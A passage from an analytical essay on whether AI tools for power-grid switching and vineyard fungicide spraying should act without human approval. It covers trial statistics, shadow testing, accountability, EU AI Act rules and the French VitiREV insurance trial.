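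If firms avoid recording hazards, developers lose the cases they most need for testing. Growers could face a similar choice about what to record. A detailed log would help them show that a mildew tool had failed, but it might also reveal to an insurer that they had skipped a check.

### Nobody asks this of people

Human operators do not have to meet the standard of 60,000 clean trials. Someone who made ten switching decisions on each of 200 shifts a year would need 30 years to reach that number, so a grid company that held people to the same standard as software would have no operators. Grid companies instead train new operators, test them and put them to work.

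A fairer test would compare the tool with the people it would replace, but this requires even more data. To distinguish reliably between an operator who causes a blackout once in 10,000 actions and a tool that does so once in 20,000, a company would need to observe roughly 470,000 actions by each.

Companies can hire new operators without such evidence because they already know a lot about how trained people behave. Statisticians call this knowledge an informative prior, and the rule of three leaves it out. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such knowledge is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen a failure. For a mildew tool, it could come from plant biology, earlier versions and other regions. If that evidence is equivalent to 50 seasons without a failure, the grower needs only 25 more to reach 75.

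The upper limit can also mislead a grower deciding whether to accept the tool. After 30 clean and independent seasons, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 10%, far above the 1 in 27 that the cautious grower in the earlier example could accept. But that grower's calculation depends on the expected failure rate, not the highest plausible one. A grower who initially considered every rate equally likely would now expect a failure in about 1 season in 32, which is low enough to accept the tool. Another common way of representing initial ignorance gives 1 in 62. Winkler and colleagues write that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and warn that such methods can conflict and that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations.

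This answers much of the case for refusing a mildew tool, provided the trials were varied enough. It answers less of the case for refusing a switching tool, because people know much less about how a new kind of software will behave in an unfamiliar emergency than about how trained operators will. What they do know, such as the surprise in Spain and Portugal, may justify more caution.

### Testing without handing over control

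In shadow operation, a tool runs on live data alongside the people who make the decisions. It records what it would have done, but its choices don't take effect, so its mistakes harm nobody. Users can then compare its proposals with their own decisions under real conditions.

Shadow operation can expose a dangerous tool much faster than it can show that a tool is safe. If one in every 100 of a tool's proposals is dangerous, there is a 95% chance that at least one dangerous proposal will appear in the first 300, which takes a month at ten proposals a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 would take 16 years at the same pace. Sixteen control rooms could show this in about a year if their grids differed enough to count as separate trials and the developer did not change the software.

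Someone also has to work out what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions. A grower can leave a few rows unsprayed when the tool advises it and see whether they become diseased, though mildew there could spread to the rest of the vineyard. On the grid, engineers have to calculate the effect of a switching action that nobody took. Staff may also worry about the shadow log. Mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed more harshly when an AI had found it, and operators could expect similar treatment if the log showed that they had overlooked a good proposal.

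Simulation can provide the emergencies that shadow operation lacks. A computer can run 60,000 severe disturbances far faster than they would occur in reality, but a clean record proves only that the tool is safe in the simulated world. A simulator that uses DC power flow, a common simplification that assumes voltage stays close to normal everywhere, could not reproduce the rising voltages of the Iberian blackout. More detailed simulators can represent voltage, but engineers still have to think of the chain of events they want to test.

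Sharing data would improve both methods. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout recommended closer data exchange among power companies. Researchers have developed ways to disguise a network's details while keeping its electrical behaviour workable. An independent laboratory could instead hold real network models and incident records, run developers' software on them and publish only the results. This would protect the network details, but the laboratory would become an attractive target for attackers.

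For farms, the most useful data come from places with different weather. If plots in the same region have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand vineyards in one region are equivalent to two independent trials a season. A hundred vineyards spread evenly over ten regions with unrelated weather are equivalent to about 18, so they could reach 75 in just over four seasons.

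## The view that some decisions belong with people who can answer for them

Some people would object to letting a switching tool act without approval even if it had passed 60,000 varied trials without causing a blackout and a common fund would pay for any blackout it did cause. They argue that a grid company owes the households it might cut off a person who can answer for the decision, and that neither a good record nor compensation can provide one.

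### The argument step by step

1. People who expose others to a serious risk owe them reasons for doing so.
2. Those reasons are worth little unless somebody has to answer questions about them and faces a penalty if they were bad.
3. An AI system can produce an explanation, but it has no job, money or liberty to lose.
4. A person should therefore make the decision.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) draws a similar contrast between relying on professionals and relying on language models. People who consult a doctor or lawyer usually hand over only part of a decision, can challenge the advice and can hold the adviser to professional standards, but those who rely on a language model may have none of these protections. The essay's statement that there is no liability is too strong, since US courts have let some claims against AI companies proceed.

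A system's accuracy also does not show whose interests it serves. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses a certified AI to predict customers' illnesses and raises their premiums accordingly. Customers could reasonably distrust the system because the insurer gains from overestimating the risk, even if it never does so. A grower might likewise distrust an accurate mildew tool from a company that sells fungicide.

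The argument is weak for a vineyard, where a grower who lets software decide when to spray mainly risks their own crop and owes nobody an explanation for losing it, although neighbours may want one if fungicide drifts onto their land. It is stronger for the electricity grid, because households cannot choose who runs the transmission network or how much risk to accept.

Even there, the argument's earlier steps show only that somebody must answer for what a system does, not that somebody must approve each action beforehand. A dairy farmer answers for the milk without approving each milking. The argument supports leaving the right to decide with people, who can still delegate.

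### Accountability, contestability and retained skill

The case for keeping people in charge often combines three concerns. Accountability means someone has to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Contestability means people can challenge a decision and get it changed or put right. Retained skill means people can still do the work when the system fails.

An arrangement can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A grid company may pay a fine two years after a blackout, although no household had a chance to object to the switching operation that caused it. A grower can override an irrigation app with one tap, even if the app's supplier disclaims all liability. A company with a good complaints procedure and clear liability may no longer employ anyone who can plan a switching sequence without software.

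Human approval identifies someone who can answer for the action and gives that person a chance to stop it, but it may do little to preserve their skill. If an operator makes 2,000 switching decisions a year and a tool proposes the action in 99% of them, the operator works out only 20 unaided. Approving the other 1,980 gives practice in judging proposals but not in devising them. Regular simulator exercises with the tool switched off would probably preserve more skill, and the company could run them whether or not it required approval for each real action.

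### Conditions for legitimate delegation

*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) proposes five conditions that delegation to an AI system should meet. Reliability is not one of them, because a reliable system can still act without proper authority or leave its users unable to supervise it. The examples below apply the conditions to a switching tool.

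| Condition | What it requires | A failure in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Users choose what to delegate and can withdraw permission | A software update turns on automatic switching by default |
| Bounded scope | The system has clear limits on what it may do alone | A tool meant for one substation starts to switch lines elsewhere |
| Intelligible oversight | Users can reconstruct what the system did and why | The log records each switch but not the overload behind it |
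| Contestability | Users can interrupt, revise or refuse an action | Staff can stop the tool but cannot reverse its last switch |
| Preserved human capacity | Users keep enough practice to supervise and judge | Nobody on shift can plan a switching sequence without the tool |

Protective relays help clarify these conditions. Engineers choose a relay's settings, it does one job, and its records allow them to reconstruct a trip. Nobody can interrupt it in the fraction of a second before it acts, but engineers can change its settings afterwards. Relays are therefore contestable if it is enough that people can revise the rule, but not if people must be able to veto every action.

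The fifth condition is the hardest to check. Mateescu argues that repeated delegation may gradually weaken people's judgement, but does not measure how quickly this happens or how much practice would prevent it. A company could measure any decline by timing its staff in the same simulated emergency each year.

The conditions also mostly protect the user, who on the grid is the operator or the grid company. A household that loses power did not authorise the tool and cannot interrupt it, so someone outside the control room, usually a regulator, needs to protect the household's interests.

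### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures face a similar problem when they give power to an expert agency. The agency knows more about its field than the legislature does, and its aims may drift from the ones the legislature set. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to US administrative law, the body of rules that governs such agencies, for ways to delegate to AI. Caputo is concerned with using AI to help govern AI, but several of the rules could also apply to a grid:

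- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A switching tool's principle might be to relieve overloads at the lowest cost while keeping the grid able to survive the loss of any one component.
- Congress must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. A regulator could similarly require separate permission before a tool disconnects customers.
- Courts often cannot judge whether an agency reached the right technical answer. They can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than plausible ones invented later. A regulator could review a sample of a tool's actions in this way.
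- Agencies must publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments. Customers could comment on the order in which districts would lose power in an emergency, though not on a switch that has to happen within five minutes.

Language models have difficulty meeting the demand for true reasons, because a model's written explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. The demand is easier to meet with a search program, which engineers can rerun with different inputs to see what changes its choice. Caputo suggests that research into the inner workings of AI could eventually let people learn more about a system's reasons than they can about an official's.

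The comparison is limited because agencies consist of people whom a court or a legislative committee can question, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. But the comparison does count against the idea that accountability requires case-by-case approval. Congress sets the terms for an agency beforehand and does not approve its individual decisions, some of which courts review afterwards.

### What EU law requires

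The EU's AI Act similarly lets high-risk systems run automatically as long as people can oversee them. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Stopping safely could be difficult on a grid, where halting halfway through a switching sequence might be worse than finishing it. The system's design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

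The same article does require approval in one case. When an AI identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. The Act has no such approval rule for electricity.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

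None of these duties applies to grid tools yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

| Type of high-risk AI | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components in electricity supply and other uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
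| Safety components of products covered by the EU laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A supplier could therefore delay compliance by installing a tool early and leaving its design alone, and this incentive would also discourage improvements. The oversight duty is not yet in force, so it cannot be what keeps AI in an advisory role today, unless companies are already preparing for it.

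### Which tools the law covers

The 2026 amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A system used only for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A switching tool could fall on either side of this line. If it switches power lines by itself, a wrong action could black out homes where people depend on medical equipment. But its supplier might describe it as software for cutting redispatch costs, which sounds like optimisation. If the tool only advises, the supplier can also argue that an operator would catch the mistake.

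The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* leave room for that argument. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdown counts as high-risk, but AI that warns a control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads does not. The draft's reason is that the warning system does not act by itself and is only one of several precautions. The two tools could be almost the same software. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reports that human involvement does not in itself prevent a high-risk classification under the draft, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

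Suppliers cannot rely on these examples. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also appeared in May 2026, before the definition changed. But if the distinction survives, it gives suppliers another reason to keep grid tools advisory, since a tool that only advises is more likely to avoid the oversight duty.

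Farming is not one of the eight areas in Annex III of the AI Act, so a mildew forecast carries no oversight duty under that annex. Farm machines come under product law instead. The amendment exempted machinery from the Act's main requirements and obliged the Commission to add equivalent ones to the machinery rules by August 2028.

The Act gives less help to people who want to challenge a decision about the grid. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, but it excludes critical infrastructure. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the exclusion covers safety components in electricity supply. A household that suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the authorities but cannot use this right to demand an explanation from the grid company. The exclusion removes the right where people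 have no choice of provider, though it may have a practical purpose, since one switching action can affect thousands of homes. A published investigation could explain the decision to all those households at once.

### Formal and real authority

An operator who approves every action may still not be making the decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies a distinction between formal and real authority that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew in 1997. Formal authority is the right to decide, which is close to what a decision right means here. Real authority is control in practice, and it tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative.

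Suppose that 10,000 switching actions are possible and a tool shows the operator the five cheapest safe ones. The operator chooses freely among the five, but the tool has ruled out the other 9,995. Its developer decided how to define "safe" and chose to rank the safe actions by cost. If the sixth-cheapest safe action costs slightly more but leaves a larger safety margin, the operator may never learn of it.

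Park studies a version of this problem in commercial language models. Developers train these models towards chosen values, such as honesty and avoiding harm, in a process called alignment. A company using such a model can change its instructions but not this training. Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after alignment, on 20 management decisions with two options each. After alignment, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In separate tests, alignment also changed which groups, such as customers or shareholders, a model put first.

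Park measures how far a model would have to move from its usual recommendation before it favoured the alternative. If the model recommends its preferred option in a share *p* of runs under neutral wording, the minimum shift is:

½ × ln(0.5 ÷ *p*) + ½ × ln(0.5 ÷ (1 − *p*))

The result is 0.51 when *p* is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. Someone who asks two models once each may find them equally firm, yet one may need a shift five times as large as the other before it changes its advice.

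Rigidity is sometimes desirable. A grid company would not want an operator in a hurry to be able to get a tool to reduce its safety margin by arguing with it. Park's results also do not apply directly to a program that searches for switching actions, because it has no comparable training in values. But someone still chose that program's priorities, and the operator who signs off may not know what they are.

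A company can recover some of this authority by setting the ranking rule itself, letting operators search the rejected options, or displaying proposals from two independently built tools. Software that gives evidence for and against several options also helps, but only with the options it includes.

### Can a company answer for a machine?

An employer is generally liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if no manager approved what they did. A company could likewise be liable for what its software does without anyone having approved it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

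One reply is that an employee is also personally accountable. An operator who makes a reckless switch can lose their job and has to live with the result, and a program has neither of these reasons to be careful. But the company can guard against recklessness by testing the software, limiting what it can do and monitoring its record, and the risk of a fine gives the company a reason to do so.

A company also needs enough control to answer for the decisions it delegates. If a supplier runs the model on its own computers and changes it without notice, the grid company may be unable to explain a bad switching decision or prevent the next one. Park describes this as accountability separating from control. The grid company could require access to records and advance notice of changes, and refuse to delegate to a tool whose supplier would not agree.

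Another reply is that some people deserve to have a human consider their case. This argument is strong when a judge sentences a defendant, but much weaker for decisions about the power grid. An operator who relieves an overloaded line does not consider each household on it, so those households would lose no personal attention if a machine did this instead.

A harder case is a choice between groups, such as cutting off one district to save the rest of the grid. People can make that choice in advance. Many grids have relays that disconnect blocks of customers when frequency falls too far, under plans that engineers and authorities have agreed on. If no plan covers the situation and there is time, a person should decide, because otherwise the software would be deciding a question of fairness that nobody had delegated to it.

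### The person who takes the blame

Requiring a human signature can also make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who was there to take over if the automated system failed, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so some of the blame was hers, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers.

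The same could happen even to a careful operator in a control room. If a tool sends 40 proposals an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, the operator can check only 12 of them. The operator must approve the other 28 unchecked or let congestion build up, and will have to explain the choice if it goes wrong.

Defenders of human approval can reply that this is an argument for better oversight rather than none. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that a person in this position needs the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to challenge the system. The AI Act similarly requires that overseers have competence, authority and support, although it sets no minimum time for a check. How well people catch errors even under good conditions is a separate, empirical question.

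In the example, the company could limit the tool to 12 proposals an hour, or hire three more operators to share the 40. It could also let the tool carry out routine actions within agreed limits and send only unusual ones for approval. The company, not the operator, should then answer for the routine actions. If it does none of these, the operator's signature on the 28 unchecked proposals shows only who was on shift and does not identify who made the decisions.

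## Do growers follow the AI once losses are insured?

Insuring growers against losses can test whether they reject software because they fear a loss or because they distrust algorithms. From 2019 to 2022, two wine cooperatives in south-west France followed software instructions on when and how much to spray, and an insurer covered their losses from disease. The trial was part of VitiREV, a publicly funded programme to reduce pesticide use in the region's vineyards.

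Raynal, Debord and colleagues (2024), in *Recommend and guarantee*, call the program an expert system, which combines models of how fungal diseases develop with rules that specialists wrote. It does not use machine learning, so the trial shows how growers respond to insured advice from software, but not whether they would accept the same advice from a neural network.

### A protocol that sets the date and the dose

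The French Vine and Wine Institute (IFV), the industry's technical institute, built the protocol from its own tools. Weather records and forecasts feed into models of downy and powdery mildew. A program called DéciTrait then calculates when the vines need protection and at what dose, given their growth stage and amount of foliage.

Further rules keep treatments to a minimum. For example, if one spray targets both mildews, the two doses together may not exceed one full dose. The protocol also delays the first treatment for as long as possible. At Buzet in 2021, DéciTrait recommended protection against downy mildew from 11 May, but the protocol delayed treatment until 31 May because nobody had seen symptoms and the modelled risk was still low. According to *Multiple agricultural risks and insurance* (Aubert, Raineau and colleagues, 2024), the version sold to growers is more cautious and recommends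 treatment against every infection event.

The cooperatives had to apply each treatment within 48 hours of the alert to keep their cover. The arrangement comes close to delegation, because they had agreed beforehand to accept the program's dates and doses. But people still drove the sprayers, and staff from IFV and the insurer watched the vines closely. Specialists also inspected untreated vines every week to see how severe the disease would have been without fungicide.

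### The contract

Groupama, a large French insurer, covered crop losses from downy mildew, powdery mildew and black rot as long as the cooperative followed the protocol. The premium was €250 per hectare, which the cooperatives said they could not afford alone, so VitiREV subsidised it and Groupama promised to refund half if it paid no compensation. The cooperatives also worried that a bad harvest would leave them unable to supply their buyers, a problem that an insurance payment would not solve.

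Growers save too little on fungicide to pay much for insurance. Aubert and colleagues cite a 2010 estimate that French growers spent an average of €394 per hectare of vines on pesticides. Halving that would save €197, which is less than the full premium. With the refund, the grower would gain €72 in a good year, before counting any extra work.

In the first year the cooperatives refused to bear any loss, so the deductible (the part of a loss the insured party pays) was zero. It then rose to 5%. Aubert, Raineau and Raynal (2022), in *Assurer les pertes dues aux maladies pour réduire l’usage des pesticides*, see this as a sign that good results had made the cooperatives less afraid of the protocol. The 2024 article gives a more practical reason, that nobody could reliably measure such small losses. Both explanations may be true, but the second makes the higher deductible weaker evidence that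 the cooperatives had become less afraid.

The two cooperatives also chose which plots to enter, and they may have picked ones where a failure would do little harm. The plots belonged to the cooperatives rather than to their members, and no family's income depended on a single plot. Even in 2022, the trial covered only about 1.4% of the 7,200 hectares on which the two cooperatives produce wine. It did not include growers with only one vineyard, who have the most to fear from a failure.

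### Three good years and a bad one

Raynal and colleagues compared the insured plots with similar plots that did not use the protocol. They measured fungicide use with an index in which one full dose over the whole area equals 1.

| Year | Insured area | Index on comparison plots | Index on insured plots | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 68 hectares | 10.5 | 6.2 | 41% |
| 2020 | 54 hectares | 10.8 | 5.3 | 50% |
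| 2021 | 78 hectares | 10.9 | 6.4 | 42% |
| 2022 | 101 hectares | 7.9 | 5.4 | 31% |

Nobody assigned the plots at random, so some of the difference may come from the choice of plots.

Published summaries of the reduction differ. Raynal and colleagues give 30 to 55%, depending on the year; Aubert and colleagues (2024) give 30 to 70%; and the French public investor Banque des Territoires (2024) gives 40 to 70%. The higher figures probably come from results for single diseases. For instance, the 2022 paper reports 70% fewer treatments against downy mildew at the Tutiac cooperative in 2019.

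The researchers seem to have revised their data for Tutiac in 2020. *Experimentation in the vineyard of an insurance protocol* (Raynal, Davadan and colleagues, 2022) reported a 65% reduction in all treatments there, with an index of 18.0 for the comparison plots. The 2024 report gives an index of 13.5 for those plots and a reduction of 54%. The range of 30 to 55% is therefore the better guide to total fungicide use.

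The protocol protected the vines well for three years. *Et si l'assurance verte pouvait aider à réduire les produits phytosanitaires* (Raineau, Aubert and colleagues, 2025) reports that disease losses stayed below 5% each year. In 2020, downy mildew destroyed about 80% of the crop on untreated vines at Buzet, but the insured plots had only a few local attacks. The cooperatives gradually enrolled more land, and Groupama reduced its premiums.

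This reduction may explain why Middle East Insurance Review's *Green insurance to help farmers reduce pesticide use* (2026) puts the premium at €100 to €200 per hectare. The refund may also explain it, since refunding half of €250 leaves €125. Accounts of the early payouts also differ. Raynal and colleagues describe small first-year payments, about equal to the premiums, while Aubert and colleagues say that Groupama paid nothing in the first few years.

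In 2022, the yield fell by about 80% on 20 hectares of organic vines at Buzet, a fifth of the insured area. Raynal and colleagues trace the failure to one rainfall reading. On 15 May, the French weather service estimated 13.1 mm of rain, but a local station had recorded 8.6 mm, and the protocol used the local figure, which changed the modelled risk from high to low. From 3 to 23 June, the program prescribed too little copper, the main organic treatment for downy mildew. On the untreated vines, the share of bunches with the disease rose from 0.3% in mid-June to 44% two weeks later.

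Many other growers at Buzet suffered similar attacks that year, so the vines might have lost part of their crop under ordinary management too. IFV has since changed the rule so that a local reading can raise the rainfall estimate but not lower it.

### The insurer leaves and the cooperatives carry on

Antraygues (2024) reports in *Etude sur les mécanismes assurantiels pour la réduction des pesticides* that the 2022 claims came to 970% of that year's premiums, and that Groupama then stopped offering the cover. If the premium per hectare had been the same every year, Groupama would have paid out about €3.25 for every euro it collected over the four years, excluding refunds and earlier claims.

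Antraygues estimates that an insurer needs claims to be no more than about 70% of premiums to make a profit. At the 2022 premium, the insurer could meet that limit only if a year that bad came no more than once in about 14 years, with no claims in the other years. Four seasons are far too few to show whether such years are that rare.

The most informative result of the trial is that, according to Antraygues, the cooperatives were still using the protocol after Groupama withdrew. If the lack of insurance had been the only obstacle, they should have gone back to their old programme, especially after such a large loss. They had seen three good years by then, and they knew what had caused the bad one. But Antraygues does not report how much land they kept under the protocol, and they may have followed it less strictly once their cover no longer depended on it.

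### Why insurers hesitated

Groupama's first problem was distinguishing disease losses from weather losses. The cooperatives also needed weather insurance, and the two kinds of cover had different terms. If a grower loses a fifth of a crop worth €10,000 per hectare, a weather policy with a 20% deductible pays nothing, but a disease policy with a 5% deductible pays €1,500 per hectare. The grower would therefore prefer the expert to attribute the loss to mildew.

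The expert often cannot tell whether mildew caused a loss. An early attack dries out the flower clusters, which fall off and leave no trace by summer. Later in the season, grapes shrivelled by the sun can look much like grapes shrivelled by mildew. Aubert and colleagues conclude that only repeated and very costly inspections could distinguish the causes.

Measuring the loss was also difficult. Vines partly compensate for damage, so disease on 10% of a bunch doesn't always reduce the harvest by 10%. Raynal and colleagues (2022) write that some affected areas yielded more than the healthy vines used for comparison. They considered this the main obstacle to using the insurance more widely.

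Groupama also had no data on past losses under the protocol, so it based the premium on IFV's own estimate of how well the protocol would work. At UMT SEVEN's *3rd Workshop ARRUPVICO* (2025), Julian Roberts of the insurance broker Willis added that policies that cover only disease tend to attract the growers most at risk. These policies also bring in no premiums for other risks, such as hail, to help pay for a bad disease year.

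European subsidy rules made the price harder to accept. Governments can pay up to 70% of the premium for crop insurance against weather, but the subsidised policies exclude disease. A 70% subsidy would have cut the €250 premium to €75. US crop insurance is also heavily subsidised, but it covers yield losses from both weather and disease, so the insurer has less need to determine which one caused a loss.

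The exclusion of disease from weather policies matters most when bad weather leads to disease. In the summer of 2023, long periods of rain encouraged mildew in French vineyards and kept many growers from spraying. They claimed on their weather policies, but insurers refused to pay because mildew had done the damage.

### How one early failure can end a good trial

A grower has to risk a crop on a spraying tool to find out how good it is. *Learning about best management practices* (Aubert, Raineau and Raynal, 2026) models this decision and shows that the order of the results matters, because a grower who loses a crop to bad advice may stop learning about the tool. Insurance that depends on using the tool can be a cost-effective way to keep the grower testing it.

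An invented example shows how this can happen. A good tool fails in 2% of seasons and a poor one in 20%, and the grower thinks there is a 90% chance that the tool on offer is good. As in the earlier vineyard example, a success saves €250 per hectare and a failure loses €4,800. If the grower considers only the average result for the coming season, the tool is worth using when its expected failure rate is below about 5%. At the start, the expected rate is:

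0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The grower therefore tries the tool. Suppose it fails in the first season. A poor tool is ten times as likely to fail as a good one, so the chance that this tool is good falls to:

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20) ≈ 47%

A failure in the first season raises the expected failure rate to about 11.5%, and the grower gives up. If the failure had come after nine good seasons, the expected rate would still have been below 5% and the grower would have continued. The ten results would be the same in both cases, but a grower who has the failure first quits before seeing the nine good seasons. A good tool has about a one in six chance of failing at least once in its first nine seasons, so about one grower in six would abandon it too soon.

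A government could pay the discouraged grower to try again. It would have to offer about €330 per hectare, the average loss that the grower now expects. It could instead sell the grower insurance that pays the full €4,800 after a failure. The grower would pay up to about €220 for this cover, and the government's average result per hectare would be:

| If the tool is in fact | Cash payment | Insurance |
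|---|---|---|
| Good | Costs €330 | Earns €124 |
| Poor | Costs €330 | Costs €740 |

If the government shares the grower's doubts, the two policies cost the same on average. If the grower is too pessimistic, insurance is cheaper because the government pays for fewer failures than the grower fears. Aubert and colleagues (2022) prove both results using a simpler model. They add that insurance also has an advantage with risk-averse growers, who would want extra cash to accept an uncertain harvest.

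The same table shows that insuring a poor tool would cost a government more than twice as much as cash payments, and would encourage growers to lose crops. The government needs some independent evidence that the tool is good before it offers insurance.

At Buzet and Tutiac, the failure fortunately came last. If the rainfall error had happened in 2019, the cooperatives might well have left the trial after one season. Instead, the insurer, Groupama, stopped after one large claim outweighed three years of premiums. Middle East Insurance Review, drawing on France's agricultural research institute INRAE, also cautions that insurance is not always enough to make growers experiment again after a bad year.

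### What 412 growers would choose

Two cooperatives are too few to show how many growers would want such a contract. *Green Insurance for Pesticide Reduction* (Lefebvre, Raineau et al., 2024) therefore asked 412 French growers to choose between hypothetical contracts that would compensate them if a program for reducing pesticides failed to control disease. After correcting for differences between the sample and French growers in general, the paper estimates that 48 to 60% would be likely to take out the insurance, depending on its terms.

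They also estimate that those growers would use 45% less fungicide on average. That figure comes from field trials of the software, since nobody in the survey changed how they sprayed.

The working-paper version, *Green Insurance for Pesticide Reduction* (2023), reports that growers converting to organic production were the most interested in the insurance. They have good reason to be, since rain easily washes off the fungicides that organic rules allow. Growers in general preferred individual contracts to group ones, and compensation for their own measured losses to payouts based on an index of disease levels in the area, measured for instance on nearby untreated vines.

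Growers might dislike an index because they distrust automated assessment, but also out of prudence, since an index can show little disease in a year when a particular grower loses most of the crop. In Antraygues' summary of the survey, the premium influenced growers' choices more than the level of cover did. This does not fit well with the idea that fear of ruin dominates their decisions, because a grower who feared ruin should care a great deal about how much the policy pays.

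The survey measured interest in the software and the insurance together, so the 48 to 60% may include people who would have used the software anyway. Those who declined may have disliked the price, the paperwork or the program.

### Other insurers, funds and guarantees

AXA Climate, part of the French insurer AXA, tried a more ambitious scheme with the cognac maker Rémy Cointreau. On 24 hectares, growers replaced all synthetic fungicides with biological and other natural products, again using an IFV tool. Antraygues reports a premium of €800 per hectare and losses of more than 30% on 18 of the hectares in 2022. AXA Climate has stayed in because it hopes to profit over several years, but it is considering paying out only when losses threaten the grower's profitability.

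A fund for maize growers in Veneto, Italy, has been more successful. Between 2015 and 2021, it covered about 42,000 hectares a year against bad weather, pests and mistakes in adopting new practices. Members paid about €3.30 per hectare without any subsidy and had to follow the regional institute's advice on pest control. Antraygues reports that pesticide use fell by 10%. The fund could charge so little because pests destroyed only 0.39% of the region's crop on average, as its founder's 29 years of research showed. Vineyards with a new protocol have neither such low losses nor such a long record of research.

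An American pilot programme in the early 2000s insured maize growers who followed advice to use less fertiliser. Growers kept a fully fertilised strip in the same field, and the insurance paid if the rest of the field yielded over 5% less than the strip. Both had the same weather, so the difference showed the effect of the advice. The programme ended after three years because insurers lacked interest and agronomic expertise. A vineyard could measure losses in the same way by keeping a few fully sprayed rows.

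Companies that sell fungicide can also guarantee their own advice. BASF has offered guaranteed disease control through its xarvio software. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, discusses Bayer's PreDiMa offer among its examples of "outcome-based" business models, in which the grower pays for a healthy crop instead of litres of product. A seller that charges a fixed fee earns more by using less fungicide, but has to pay under the guarantee if it uses too little.

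There is little public evidence on how growers behave under these guarantees. Even high uptake would be hard to interpret, because a seller worried about claims can make its software so cautious that it recommends spraying almost as often as before. Growers who followed it would then be taking very little risk.

### Distrust or fear of loss?

The cooperatives refused to bear any loss in the first year, which fits the view that exposure to loss holds growers back. But VitiREV gave them a subsidy and weekly expert support as well as insurance, and no comparable group used the protocol without insurance. The contract also required the cooperatives to follow the program. Their compliance therefore shows that they accepted the whole package, and the effect of the insurance alone remains unknown.

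The growers continued to follow the AI without cover, which suggests that the obstacle was more likely its unproven performance. If so, insurance mattered because it let them gather evidence about that performance, after which they could manage without cover. A temporary subsidy would then be more useful than a permanent one.

Algorithm aversion did not stop these cooperatives from letting a program set their treatments. But they were volunteers, and the program came from an institute French growers already knew. Marc Raynal, who led the work at IFV, told Antraygues that the arrangement depended on trust between the institute, the insurer and the cooperatives. The trial did not compare the program with a human adviser giving equally good advice, so it cannot contradict the German survey in which wheat farmers preferred the human adviser.

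The results apply only partly to AI. A lost crop costs the same whether a disease model or a neural network gave the advice, so insurance should reduce the fear of loss equally well. But a neural network's failures would be harder to correct. After the 2022 failure, researchers could rerun the disease model without the rainfall correction, find the fault and write a new rule. With a neural network, they might find the input that changed the advice but have no single rule to rewrite.

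Massfeller and Storm have outlined a follow-up experiment that would vary whether insurance covers a loss. This would better distinguish between the explanations, but participants' choices would still be hypothetical. In a field trial, researchers could give the same software to several hundred growers, offer insurance to a random half, and count how often each group skips a spray when the software recommends skipping it.

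## What keeps AI advisory in grid control rooms?

Staff at grid companies still approve switching actions one at a time, even though the companies already pass most of their losses on to customers. The French wine cooperatives, by contrast, let a program set their spraying dates once an insurer covered the losses. TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, has one of the first AI decision support tools to reach a control room, and its operators still make every final choice.

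### One overload, from forecast to switch

TenneT's GridOptions tool covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have pushed lines closer to their limits. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how staff check each evening whether the grid can carry the next day's forecast flows, both with everything in service and after the loss of any one component. The check might show, for example, that a line will overload at 8:00 the next morning if a neighbouring line fails.

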